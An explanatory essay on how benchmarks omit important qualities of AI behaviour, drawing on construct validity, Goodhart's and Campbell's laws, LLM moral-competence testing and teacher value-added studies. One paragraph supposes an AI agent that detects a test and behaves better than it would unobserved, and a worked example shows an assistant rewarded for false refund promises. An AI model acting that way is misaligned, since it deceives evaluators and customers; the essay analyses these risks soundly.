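# Benchmarks that omit the dimensions of AI behaviour that matter most

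## What a benchmark score is and how it can leave something out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. A developer runs a system on the tasks, applies the rule to each answer and reports a number, usually a percentage. GSM8K, for example, is a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems, and a system's score is the share of problems where its final answer matches the answer key. Because everyone uses the same problems and key, different laboratories can compare their results.

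People usually look at an AI system's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to learn how well the system reasons through problems with several steps. Testing specialists call such a quality a construct, which is something a test maker wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as reasoning or honesty. A proxy is the measurable quantity used in its place. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) contrast a construct with a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook.

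An omitted dimension is an aspect of a system's behaviour that matters a great deal to the people who rely on a benchmark score, but that either doesn't affect the score or affects it in the wrong direction, so that better behaviour earns fewer points.

### Five steps from a quality to a number

Someone who makes and uses a benchmark score names the construct, chooses tasks, sets a scoring rule, averages the results and then uses the number. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divides the work similarly into a phenomenon (its word for the construct), a task, a metric and a claim. Something can be left out at any of these steps.

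Suppose a phone company wants to buy an AI assistant to answer customers' written complaints. It scores the candidates by how many tickets they close, where a ticket is the record of one customer's problem.

The company starts with the goal of good customer service, which its managers define more precisely as "resolving customers' problems quickly". The definition leaves out telling customers the truth about their refunds, probably because honesty seemed too obvious to mention.

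The company builds its tasks from 1,000 tickets in last spring's archive, because the archive is at hand. Nine hundred of them are routine (forgotten passwords, changes of address) and a hundred are billing disputes. The archive has no tickets from customers who gave up before writing in, and few from customers in real distress, who mostly telephoned. Bean and colleagues give a real example of this problem. AIME is a mathematics exam taken without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses AIME questions has the same easy numbers, so its scores are a poor guide to how well a model handles larger ones.

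The scoring rule then gives one point if the ticket closes within a day and the customer does not reopen it within a week, and zero otherwise. A correct explanation earns the point, but so does a confident false promise that the refund will arrive next month, or a reply so tiresome that the customer gives up. Passing a hard case to a human colleague leaves the ticket open and scores zero. The billing disputes in the sample test the assistant's honesty, but the score does not reflect whether it was honest. GSM8K has a milder version of this gap, since a model that reaches the right number by faulty working gets full marks.

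Averaging can hide results that the scoring rule recorded. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 tickets are routine and 100 are disputes. Assistant A closes 95% of the routine tickets and 40% of the disputes, while assistant B closes 88% and 90%. A scores higher overall, 89.5% to 88.2%, despite failing on most of the disputes. The psychologist Samuel Messick described this property in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), using the example of a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus. A total score lets good work on some algebra skills make up for poor work on others. Requiring a minimum mark in each prerequisite skill would prevent this.

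Finally, the company uses the number, and an omission can enter here even if every earlier step was sound. Suppose the managers wanted the closure rate only to estimate how many tickets their human staff would still have to handle. The figure is reasonable for that purpose. If the marketing department then cites it as proof that customers get good service, honesty becomes an omitted dimension, even though nobody has changed the test.

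### What people do with AI benchmark scores

People use the same benchmark scores for different purposes. Buyers consult them when choosing a model, often on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by score. Developers use them during training. Salaudeen and colleagues note that organisations use such measurements to allocate resources and plan further training, and warn that if the benchmark misses the ability the developers care about, the extra training may amount to "teaching to the test". Companies also advertise with scores, and their claims can go beyond the evidence, as when someone infers general reasoning ability from results on graduate-level exam questions. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, a classification that brings a developer considerably more obligations. A benchmark that misses the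 risk would falsely reassure regulators.

There are still good reasons to rely on benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a training method that raises scores on several benchmarks tends to help on new, real-world tasks too. Shared tests such as ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, also gave universities and companies an agreed way to measure progress.

### Construct validity and its two faults

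Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct. Messick insisted that it belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself, so the same results can be good evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It is a short inference from this to the claim that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but a long one to the claim that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and Olympiad results provide little evidence of these. The researchers often advise keeping the benchmark and narrowing the claim.

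Messick named two ways a test can fall short. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. The phone company's test has this fault because it doesn't measure honesty or knowing when to fetch a human. In construct-irrelevant variance, the test is too broad, and scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. The irrelevant element can make a test harder, as when the prose of a history exam is so difficult that weak readers fail however much history they know. It can also make a test easier, as when a pupil has already read the passage in a comprehension exam.

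Both kinds of irrelevant variance also occur in AI benchmarks. Some benchmarks require answers in a strict format, and Bean and colleagues observe that the format alone can cause a model to fail, which lowers its score for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. Reused questions are more likely to have appeared in a model's training data, which makes them similar to the familiar passage in the comprehension exam.

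It is not always clear what counts as irrelevant. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas. This seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers' standards include it in a wider construct, "mathematical power". A benchmark maker who excludes presentation as irrelevant may therefore be removing something users wanted.

Messick held that every assessment has both faults. Part of the reason is practical. A long, realistic task reveals a lot about how someone handles that task but leaves time for few others, while a test of many short questions covers more ground but examines each part less closely. Since every test leaves something out, anyone who criticises a benchmark for a gap has to show that the missing part matters for the claim somebody wants to make.

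Specialists disagree about what validity covers. Messick included the social consequences of using a test, and some colleagues objected that this put too much into the concept. He replied that value judgements had always been part of what scores mean. But he counted a bad consequence against a test's validity only if it stemmed from a fault in the test, such as underrepresentation. Salaudeen and colleagues treat consequences as a separate kind of validity. For benchmarks, checking what happens once people act on the scores matters more than the choice of label, because some of the worst effects of an omission appear only then.

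### Unseen, neglected or penalised

The mildest effect of an omission is that a feature goes unseen. If the phone company runs its test and files the results, it does not know which assistants, if any, lie about refunds. It could still buy a dishonest one, but only by bad luck, since nothing in the procedure favours dishonesty.

People neglect what a score leaves out when they have a reason to raise the score and limited means of doing so. Suppose the company pays the assistant's vendor for each closed ticket. The vendor's engineers will put off checking refund dates, because that takes time away from work on closing tickets. Honesty doesn't lower the score here, but it takes effort that could be used to raise it. Rating teachers by value added, the part of a pupil's test gain that a statistical model attributes to the teacher, raises the same worry.

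A scoring rule can also penalise a feature. Suppose an honest assistant tells a customer that a refund will take six weeks and can't be sped up, and the annoyed customer keeps the ticket open. If the assistant instead promises the money by Friday, the ticket closes and stays closed at least until the week for reopening has passed. If honesty lowers the closure rate on the hundred disputes from 90% to 55%, the overall score falls by 3.5 points, which is more than A's lead over B.

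This last case, where the benchmark penalises honesty, is worse than neglect. Neglect does harm only if somebody shifts effort, but a penalty does harm even if every product is finished and nobody tries to game the benchmark, because a buyer who picks the top scorer is selecting against honesty. Adding more tickets of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking more precise. A separate honesty test would reveal the problem, but the penalty would remain for as long as the company chose products by closure rate.

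### Goodhart, Campbell and McNamara

Long before AI benchmarks existed, people in economics, social research and marketing had expressed parts of this idea as maxims. The best known, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began targeting the quantity of money to control inflation. Each chose the measure of money that had shown the most stable relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018) that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he proposed that any stable pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The remark is now easiest to find in a reprint, Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*.

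Goodhart describes his law as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation, though people sometimes cite it as if it were a theorem. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities. It is stronger than Goodhart's, which described only a tendency. It also leaves out Goodhart's point that authorities that set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may ignore manipulation when they notice it.

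Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, stated his own law in the mid-1970s. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law concerns a number that stops being informative, but Campbell thought that the work itself also gets worse. In one of his examples, an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, which led to hurried, ineffective interviews. Rating them by job placements led them to concentrate on the easiest cases and neglect the people who most needed help. In another example, police forces were under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing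 to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some that the burglar had not committed.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but he had one telling comparison. In Chicago, elaborate safeguards protected the vote count and very few protected the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, because jobs, money and power had long depended on the votes, while hardly anyone had used the census figures for political decisions until recently.

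Both laws require somebody to respond to the measure, whereas the McNamara fallacy requires only a decision-maker who looks at nothing but numbers. Daniel Yankelovich, an American opinion researcher, coined the term in a 1971 speech to sales executives, naming it after Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for much of the Vietnam War. Yankelovich described four stages. People first measure what is easy to measure, which is fine in itself. They then disregard what is hard to measure or give it an arbitrary value, next presume that it is unimportant, and finally deny that it exists. According to a story that may have been embellished, McNamara was listing measures of the war's progress in 1962 when Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general, told him that the list lacked an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled it in and asked what it was. When Lansdale said it meant the feelings of ordinary rural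 Vietnamese, McNamara erased it and said he could not measure it.

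## Why some qualities are hard to put a number on

People often say, as McNamara did, that a quality can't be measured. They may mean, for example, that nobody agrees what the quality is, or that the evidence will take ten years to arrive. These obstacles need separating because a remedy for one often doesn't help with another.

### What gets in the way

Wisdom has no agreed definition. Suppose a user asks an AI system whether to give up a secure job to look after a sick parent. One judge thinks a wise adviser would weigh the considerations and recommend a course, while another thinks a wise adviser would ask questions and leave the decision to the user. Collecting more answers will not settle the matter, because the judges disagree about what counts as wise. Tests of moral competence already have this problem. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, researchers have each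 defined it in their own way and reached different conclusions about what models can do.

Research taste, the sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, has no answer key. If an AI system recommends one experiment out of twenty and the laboratory runs only that one, nobody finds out whether the other nineteen would have taught it more. When experiments take little time and money, testers can run all twenty and check. They can't do that for a decade-long research programme, so they ask people to rate the proposal, and irrelevant things can sway ratings. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and other choices, some written by people and some by language models. They agreed less with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, regardless of who actually had. Length and typing errors also made a difference.

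Some effects take years to appear. A user who has an assistant draft every difficult email may, after two years, be less able to write one alone, or may have learned a good deal from the drafts. No single conversation shows which has happened, and by the time a study had run long enough to find out, the company would probably have replaced the model.

Tact depends on context. Telling someone "This business plan won't work" is kind if they are about to borrow money for it, but may be cruel if their late husband wrote it. A grader who has only the transcript often can't tell which situation the person was in.

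Some qualities are also hard to measure because they show only in rare situations. Suppose that in one conversation out of 50,000 a user mentions chest pain while asking for help with a spreadsheet. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has only about a 2% chance of containing such a case, so testers would learn almost nothing from it about how the system behaves in an emergency. Testers can write emergencies themselves, but to be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than one emergency in 1,000, they would have to run about 3,000 without seeing a failure. They would also have to assume that the emergencies they wrote resemble real ones.

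Finally, a system may behave differently during a test. Say a company wants to know whether an AI agent with access to staff email will leave private messages alone when nobody is checking. If the trial uses made-up employees and a secret that is too easy to find, the model may detect the test and may then behave better than it would at work. More realistic tests help. Asking the model whether it noticed the test helps much less, because being tested may also affect its answer.

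### Numbers that travel

Tact is hard to score because the grader needs to know the people involved, and numbers are useful largely because readers can use them without that kind of knowledge. *Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), takes the point about numbers from the historian Theodore Porter. A written assessment can be subtle, but readers need a lot of shared background to interpret it. Turning it into a number removes whatever depends on context, so people without that background can compare it with other numbers and add them up.

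English land measurement is one example. A hide was the amount of land that would support an average family, so it was small in a fertile valley and large in poor country. A king who gave each soldier a hide treated them equally in the way that mattered to them. But only locals could say how big a hide was, which made it unworkable for a distant government. Centralised administration therefore favoured the acre, which is the same size everywhere, whether or not a family can live on it. A benchmark percentage is like the acre. A buyer can use it to compare two AI systems without knowing anything about the tasks, but for the same reason can't use it to tell whether either system would suit the buyer's customers.

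Nguyen is mainly concerned with value capture, which happens when people whose values are rich, subtle or still forming meet a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and the simple version comes to dominate their decisions. In one of his stories, a couple on a long European holiday refuse to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits. A better-documented case comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the law school rankings in *US News & World Report*. Before the rankings, schools pursued different missions and applicants had to ask themselves what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most applicants seemed to want the "best" school, as the rankings defined it.

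The law schools' administrators responded to the rankings much as Goodhart and Campbell would have expected, since a lower rank meant fewer donations and applicants. Many of the applicants, though, cared about the rank itself. Value capture can happen even when nothing concrete depends on a ranking. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life, and governments became deeply invested in their positions even though the index's committee warned loudly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification.

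People may also keep describing their values as they did before while judging success by the metric. Nguyen imagines an academic who still claims to seek truth but rates each article by its citations. The same would be true of a laboratory whose staff sincerely want honest models but judge every new version by its leaderboard rank.

Nguyen thinks people adopt the simple version partly because numbers are easy to take in, and psychologists have found that people are readier to believe what they can process easily. A standard number also makes a decision easy to justify to others. He thinks choosing better metrics won't help much, because any metric that a large institution can use has to be narrow and rigid enough for strangers to collect, audit and add up. He doesn't object to people using a metric as a tool if they check now and then whether it serves what they really want, and drop it if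 it doesn't.

His evidence consists mostly of historical and sociological case studies, which show convincingly that value capture happens but give weaker support to his claim that it is common. *The Score* (2026), his book for general readers, starts from the puzzle of why scoring systems give so much pleasure in games and so much misery at work. According to the reader's notes in *The Score by C. Thi Nguyen*, part of the explanation is that people can't opt out of life as easily as they can leave a game. The book offers no cure, and Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes Nguyen on whether readers can stop playing by other people's scores: "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here."

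In *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), the historian Jerry Muller criticises what he calls metric fixation, the belief that standardised numbers can replace judgement based on experience, that publishing them makes institutions accountable, and that tying pay or reputation to them is the best way to motivate people. In one of his examples, an authority publishes surgeons' death rates, and some surgeons respond by avoiding the sickest patients, whose deaths would worsen their figures. The published rate can then improve while the people who most need an operation go without one. Muller would still keep metrics, but he thinks they work best when practitioners help to design them and use them to find their own mistakes, without rewards or penalties. He points to hospitals that reduced infections in this way. Even then, somebody has to judge what to measure and what the result means.

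### The case for measuring anyway

Douglas Hubbard, a consultant on decisions and risk, thinks people give up on measurement far too early. In Clearer Thinking's *Measuring everything that matters* (2024), an interview with Spencer Greenberg, he defines a measurement as a quantifiable reduction in uncertainty that comes from observation, so it need not be exact. He argues that if a quality matters, it has observable consequences. Once people know what they would see if there were more of it, they can collect data and analyse it with simple mathematics.

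Greenberg asked Hubbard about measuring love. Hubbard asked whether people had ever seen one couple more in love than another and, if so, what they had seen. Greenberg suggested that some people would say this measures only the correlates of love. Hubbard answered that a mechanical bathroom scale doesn't measure weight directly either, since it measures how far a spring has moved.

A useful measurement can also take very few observations. In Analytics' *Explaining ‘How to Measure Anything’* (2014), Hubbard and Douglas Samuelson say that as few as five can substantially reduce uncertainty. Suppose the phone company from the earlier example wants to know how late its refunds arrive, compared with the dates its assistant promised. A manager picks five disputes at random and finds delays of 0, 4, 9, 15 and 30 days. The chance that all five fall above the median for all disputes is one half to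 the fifth power, or 1 in 32, and the chance that all five fall below it is the same. The median will therefore lie between the lowest and highest of five random cases 15 times out of 16, or about 94% of the time. A range of 0 to 30 days is wide, but it took an hour to find, and it makes a typical delay of two months unlikely.

Hubbard wants people to begin with the decision a measurement is supposed to support. In more than 80 analyses of major decisions, his firm compared what clients measured with what would have helped them most. It found that clients almost always neglected the things they knew least about, where new information would have been worth most. These are a consultant's figures about his own clients, but the pattern resembles the first steps of the McNamara fallacy. Hubbard's argument is a good answer to McNamara, because the feelings of Vietnamese villagers had consequences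 people could observe, such as whom they fed and whom they warned.

But the argument proves less than a benchmark maker needs. Learning something about a quality is much easier than ranking ten AI systems on it, and a ranking that is reliable today may become unreliable once developers train their systems to do well on it. In his question about love, Hubbard also assumes that observers will roughly agree on what they saw, whereas the two judges of wise advice would disagree.

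Psychologists have produced stronger evidence for trusting numbers. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgement with fixed formulas as ways to use facts about a person to predict, for example, whether a patient will relapse. The formulas nearly always did at least as well. In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Experts did clearly better in only a few, about 6% by one count, and many of the rest were close to ties. Hubbard and Samuelson report that formulas won in 144 of 150 studies, but that figure seems to count ties as wins.

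People are good at gathering information but seem to be less good at combining it, partly because they weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. A formula may still depend on a nurse to notice that a patient looks frightened. A more important limit is that the researchers in these studies eventually learned the outcome and could check the predictions against it. Where such a check is possible, the results are a good reason to distrust an expert's overall impression, even if the quality feels too subtle for arithmetic. The economist Kirabo Jackson's index of pupils' behaviour, for example, captures part of a "soft" quality with a simple formula based on school records such as absences and suspensions. But nobody could run Meehl's contest on wisdom, because nobody could tell whether the expert or the formula had judged it better.

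### An attempt to test moral competence

Moral competence in language models is a good test of these arguments, because people disagree about what it is and there is often no answer key. In February 2026 a group led by the philosopher Julia Haas, with members from Google DeepMind and several universities, proposed in *Nature* how to evaluate it. They distinguish moral performance, giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, giving those answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A pupil who copies a neighbour's exam answers can get full marks without knowing the subject. A model may have learned from so much human writing about ethics that it can imitate moral reasoning without doing any, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Such a model may fail on a case unlike those it has seen. Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026) that people who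 talk of models' "moral expertise" assume a capacity for which no tests exist.

A test that records only a model's choices can help a company decide which model to use, but it can't show what the model was responding to. Philosophy Bench, described in The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, gives models 100 dilemmas and scores whether they lean towards duties or outcomes. Claude Opus 4.7 went along with only 24% of the requests that would have broken a moral duty.

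Haas and colleagues propose testing models on cases that are unlikely to appear in their training data. OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish news report, gives their example of a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The case looks like incest, but the moral considerations are different, and a model that condemns it as incest is probably reacting to the words.

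Testers would also change one detail of a case at a time. Some changes should alter the model's verdict. For example, deceiving a spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine if it keeps a surprise party secret. Moving the deception from Monday to Tuesday should make no difference. Testers would then repeat each case with different wording and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended.

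Testers can check whether a model's judgement stays the same without knowing whether it is right, so they can partly do without an answer key. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) uses this idea to test whether a model picks out the same moral features of a case after changes that should not matter morally. The method avoids using a second language model as judge, because the judge would need the same sensitivity that is being tested. Stability is necessary for competence but far from proof of it, since a model that overlooked the same feature every time would still pass.

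Early results from such tests were discouraging. One study found that irrelevant emotional detail could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. But Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that some low scores are due to flaws in the tests. They re-examined MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote rubrics, or lists of points that a good analysis should make. Three leading models covered 68% to 72% of the rubrics, by weight, when they wrote open-ended analyses, but 84% to 89% when they were asked to write a rubric, as the philosophers had been. About 44% of the human rubrics also broke the benchmark's own rule about how general they should be, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

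This is good evidence that the original scores understated what models know about ethics, but weaker evidence of competence. When writing rubrics, LLaMA 3.1 8B covered 86% of the points, more than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its open-ended analyses scored 54% to Gemini's 72%. If a small model can beat a leading one at writing rubrics, the task probably measures a widely shared ability to list considerations. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that writing a rubric shows a model's knowledge, while an open-ended answer shows whether it can organise that knowledge into a reasonable judgement.

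Moral standards differ between cultures, and no test can decide which standard a model should meet. Haas and colleagues suggest a global initiative to develop separate evaluations for different cultures, but this would be a large undertaking and would still leave disagreements within each culture. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models match human judgements well when most people agree, but fail to reflect the range of views when people are divided. Measuring whether a model matches the majority is therefore least informative in the hardest cases. The facsimile problem also remains. Once an unfamiliar case is published, developers can train on it, and a sufficiently good imitation would pass every test that checks only answers.

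### Unmeasured, costly or unmeasurable

The phone company's test didn't measure honesty, but it could easily have done so by comparing the refund dates promised in the transcripts with the real dates in the accounts. Nobody had made that comparison. When people say a quality can't be measured, often it would be easy to measure and nobody has done it.

Other qualities are expensive to measure. To learn how an assistant affects its users' independence, researchers would have to follow people for years, preferably alongside a similar group without the assistant. Measuring conduct in emergencies takes thousands of varied cases. Judging tact requires graders who know the setting, and judging whole pieces of professional work requires experts to read them. An organisation can decide whether the expense is justified by asking Hubbard's question about which decision the measurement would serve.

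Some qualities may be unmeasurable, at least for now. People disagree about what wisdom is, so nobody can yet produce a ranking of AI systems by wisdom that everyone should accept. Testers who see only a model's answers can't be sure whether it responds to moral reasons or imitates people who do. Researchers who learn to read a model's internal workings may eventually do better. Even so, a tester can report that in 70% of conversations a system asked about the user's circumstances before giving advice, and let readers decide whether that was wise.

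## How teachers are scored by test gains, and what the score misses

Many American states and school districts score teachers by value added, the teacher's estimated contribution to pupils' test gains, and have used the scores in decisions about pay, tenure and dismissal. Economists have since followed pupils for years through school, tax and court records to see whether the teachers who raised test results most also did the most good. Records that long are not yet available for checking AI benchmarks.

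### How the calculation works

A statistician first predicts each pupil's score on this year's test from earlier scores and background, such as parental education and past absences. Suppose the predictions are 62 points for Maya, 75 for Ben and 80 for Chloe, and the pupils score 66, 74 and 86. The differences, +4, −1 and +6, are called residuals.

The statistician then averages the residuals of all the pupils a teacher taught. These three residuals average +3. If the rest of a class of 25 did about as well, the class scored an average of 3 points above what similar pupils usually score.

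Some of those 3 points may be luck. A few pupils may have guessed well, or roadworks may have distracted the class next door. The last step therefore shrinks the average towards zero, the score of an average teacher, and shrinks it further when there is less data.

Jackson (2016), in *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, uses a model that looks like this in slightly simplified form:

$$y_i = bX_i + \theta_j + u_c + \varepsilon_i$$

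Here $y_i$ is pupil $i$'s score, $X_i$ stands for the pupil's earlier scores and background, and $b$ is the set of weights that turns them into a prediction. The other three terms make up the residual: $\theta_j$ is the effect of teacher $j$, $u_c$ is luck that a whole class shares, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything peculiar to the pupil. To estimate $\theta_j$, the statistician multiplies the teacher's average residual by a reliability, $\lambda_j$, which lies between 0 and 1. For a teacher with $m$ classes of $n$ pupils each, it is

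$$\lambda_j = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \frac{1}{m}\left(\sigma_u^2 + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n}\right)}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is a variance, the square of the standard deviation, which measures spread. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points for true teacher effects, 2 points for shared class luck and 10 points for the individual pupil, so the variances are 4, 4 and 100. With one class of 25, the reliability is 4 / (4 + 4 + 4), or one third, and the average residual of +3 becomes a value added of +1. If the teacher gets the same average over four such classes, the reliability rises to 4 / (4 + 2), or two thirds, and the value added rises to +2. A score near zero can therefore belong to an average teacher or to a new teacher with very little data.

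All this assumes that the model accounts for every important difference between one teacher's pupils and another's. If a principal gives one teacher the children whose parents help most with homework, and the model includes no data on homework, that teacher's score will be too high. Jackson reduces the risk by comparing pupils only within a "track", a group of pupils at the same school who take the same core courses at the same level.

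### The dispute over accuracy

Fifth-grade teachers can't change their pupils' fourth-grade scores. Yet *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) recounts that when the economist Jesse Rothstein tested value-added models, they showed large "effects" of fifth-grade teachers on fourth-grade scores. This is probably because schools sort pupils into classes in ways related to how they have been doing, and the models' estimates of teaching include some of the effect of that sorting.

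The best-known reply came in 2014, in two papers by the economists Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff. The first used changes in teaching staff to test the models. When a teacher with high value added joins a grade, the grade's average score should rise by the amount the teacher's record predicts. Sorting pupils between classrooms can't produce such a rise, because the average includes every classroom in the grade. The scores moved roughly as predicted, which suggests that the models had little bias.

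Backes, Cowan and colleagues (2024) repeated this test in Massachusetts in *How to Measure a Teacher*. They found that average test scores changed by between 0.91 and 1.12 points, depending on the controls, for every point of change that the teachers' records predicted. A value of 1 would mean no bias.

The second paper, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, linked school records to tax records for more than a million children. Pupils taught by teachers with high value added were more likely to attend college and earned more as adults. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff estimated that replacing the 5% of teachers with the lowest test effects would raise pupils' lifetime earnings by about $250,000 per classroom (quoted in Rose, Schellenberg and Shem-Tov, 2021, *The Effects of Teacher Quality on Adult Criminal Justice Contact*). In a class of 25, that is $10,000 per pupil over a working life. Rothstein,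 using data from North Carolina, replied that such results are sensitive to the choice of controls, and Chetty and his co-authors wrote a further response. The long-run results are probably less secure than the staffing test. Still, the evidence strongly suggests that test gains reflect something about teaching.

The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) was more cautious, reporting that differences between teachers account for about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores. The statement points out that teachers can still have important effects. Pupils' scores vary so much for other reasons, such as family background and poverty, that even an important difference between teachers is a small share of the total. But this makes a teacher's contribution hard to isolate. Standard errors are large even with several years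 of data, so rankings are unstable. In the few studies that assigned teachers to classes at random, a teacher's earlier score predicted the next class's gains, but the correlation was generally below 0.5.

The Association also observed that most of the favourable evidence came from districts where little depended on the scores, and might not hold once jobs depended on them. Value-added researchers replied in *Discussion of the American Statistical Association's Statement (2014) on Using Value-Added Models*. They agreed with parts of the statement but regarded several of the issues as largely resolved.

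Most of this argument is about whether value-added scores correctly measure a teacher's effect on test scores. Even if they measure it perfectly, a teacher who persuades a bored fourteen-year-old to keep coming to school may get no credit, because the boy's algebra score in May is no higher than the model predicted.

### Teachers who change behaviour

Jackson set out to measure that kind of contribution. He used records of 573,963 ninth-graders, mostly aged 14 or 15, in 872 North Carolina public schools between 2005 and 2012, with 5,195 English teachers and 6,854 mathematics teachers. The state had no test of motivation or self-restraint, but it did have records of what pupils did. From these he built a behaviour index:

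$$0.38(\text{average grade}) + 0.31(\text{reached tenth grade on time}) - 0.15(\text{suspended}) - 0.21\ln(1 + \text{absences})$$

The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of several measures that best captures what they have in common. Because of the logarithm, the difference between no absences and five counts for more than the difference between twenty and twenty-five.

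In Jackson's data, the behaviour index predicted a pupil's future much better than test scores did. Among pupils with similar backgrounds and earlier records, one whose behaviour index was a standard deviation higher was 15.8 percentage points more likely to graduate from high school, compared with 1.86 points for one whose test scores were a standard deviation higher. A rise of one standard deviation takes a pupil from the middle of the range to about the 85th percentile.

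That comparison is between pupils, and a school can't take credit for a pupil who arrived punctual and hard-working. So Jackson ran the value-added calculation again with the behaviour index in place of the test score, which gave each teacher one score for effects on tests and another for effects on behaviour. To see whether either score predicted how pupils fared later, he calculated the scores from the teacher's other years. Otherwise one unusually good class would have raised both the teacher's score and the graduation rate, and made the two look connected.

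The correlation between the two scores was only 0.22, so differences in one account for less than 5% of the variation in the other. Jackson reports in *The Full Measure of a Teacher*, his account for general readers in Education Next, that nearly 40% of teachers in the bottom third for improving behaviour were above average at raising test scores, compared with 58% of those in the top third. A district that chose teachers by test gains alone would have almost no information about how well they improve behaviour.

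The behaviour score measured something real that the tests missed, so the low correlation was not simply due to noise. Teachers who had improved behaviour in other years also improved it in the year Jackson was studying, but their pupils' test scores were no better once he allowed for the teachers' test effects.

A teacher's effect on behaviour also mattered more for graduation. A teacher one standard deviation better at raising test scores increased a pupil's chance of graduating by 0.12 percentage points, while a teacher one standard deviation better at improving behaviour increased it by 1.47 points. The average teacher in the data had about 54 pupils a year, so the behaviour effect comes to roughly four extra graduates every five years, and the test-score effect to one about every 15 years.

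The behaviour index includes grades and promotion to tenth grade, and pupils need to pass English and mathematics to graduate, so a teacher who marks generously would raise both the index and the graduation rate without teaching anybody anything. Jackson therefore repeated the analysis using each ninth-grade teacher's effect on pupils' tenth-grade marks, which other teachers gave. The gain in graduation was almost the same, 1.46 points. Pupils of teachers who improved behaviour were also more likely to take the SAT, a college entrance exam, and to plan on a four-year college. Generous marking is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result.

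Pupils who took the SAT scored slightly higher if their teachers were better at raising test scores, but not if their teachers were better at improving behaviour. Replacing one measure of teachers with the other would therefore be a mistake.

In the article for general readers, Jackson also reports that 93% of the top tenth of teachers for graduation were in the top tenth for behaviour, while only 20% were in the top tenth for test scores. The method may partly explain this gap. The article describes the graduation effects at the other end of the scale as "predicted", and if Jackson predicted them from the same two scores, the score with the larger effect would almost automatically have more influence on the ranking. The 0.12 and 1.47 figures are safer to rely on.

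Jackson advises districts against paying teachers by the behaviour index. A teacher can raise the index by giving higher grades or by not reporting a fight, and pupils would gain nothing from either. The index is informative partly because nobody in North Carolina had a reason to manipulate it, much as with Campbell's Chicago census.

He suggests that a district could reward teachers for how their pupils behave the following year, when somebody else keeps the records. It could also use classroom observations and surveys of pupils and parents, which are harder for teachers to adjust, or work out which teaching practices improve behaviour and reward those. Hiring by qualifications would probably not help, because experience, certification and licensing exam scores predicted teachers' effects on test scores but not on behaviour.

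### Arrests, college and other states

Rose, Schellenberg and Shem-Tov linked the school records of more than 1.7 million North Carolina pupils and 33,000 teachers to the state's criminal records to test whether teachers in grades four to eight affected a pupil's chance of being arrested between the ages of 16 and 21. Their behaviour index left out grades, and they measured absences and suspensions the year after the pupil had left the teacher's class, so that teachers would not score better simply by punishing less or forgetting to record an absence.

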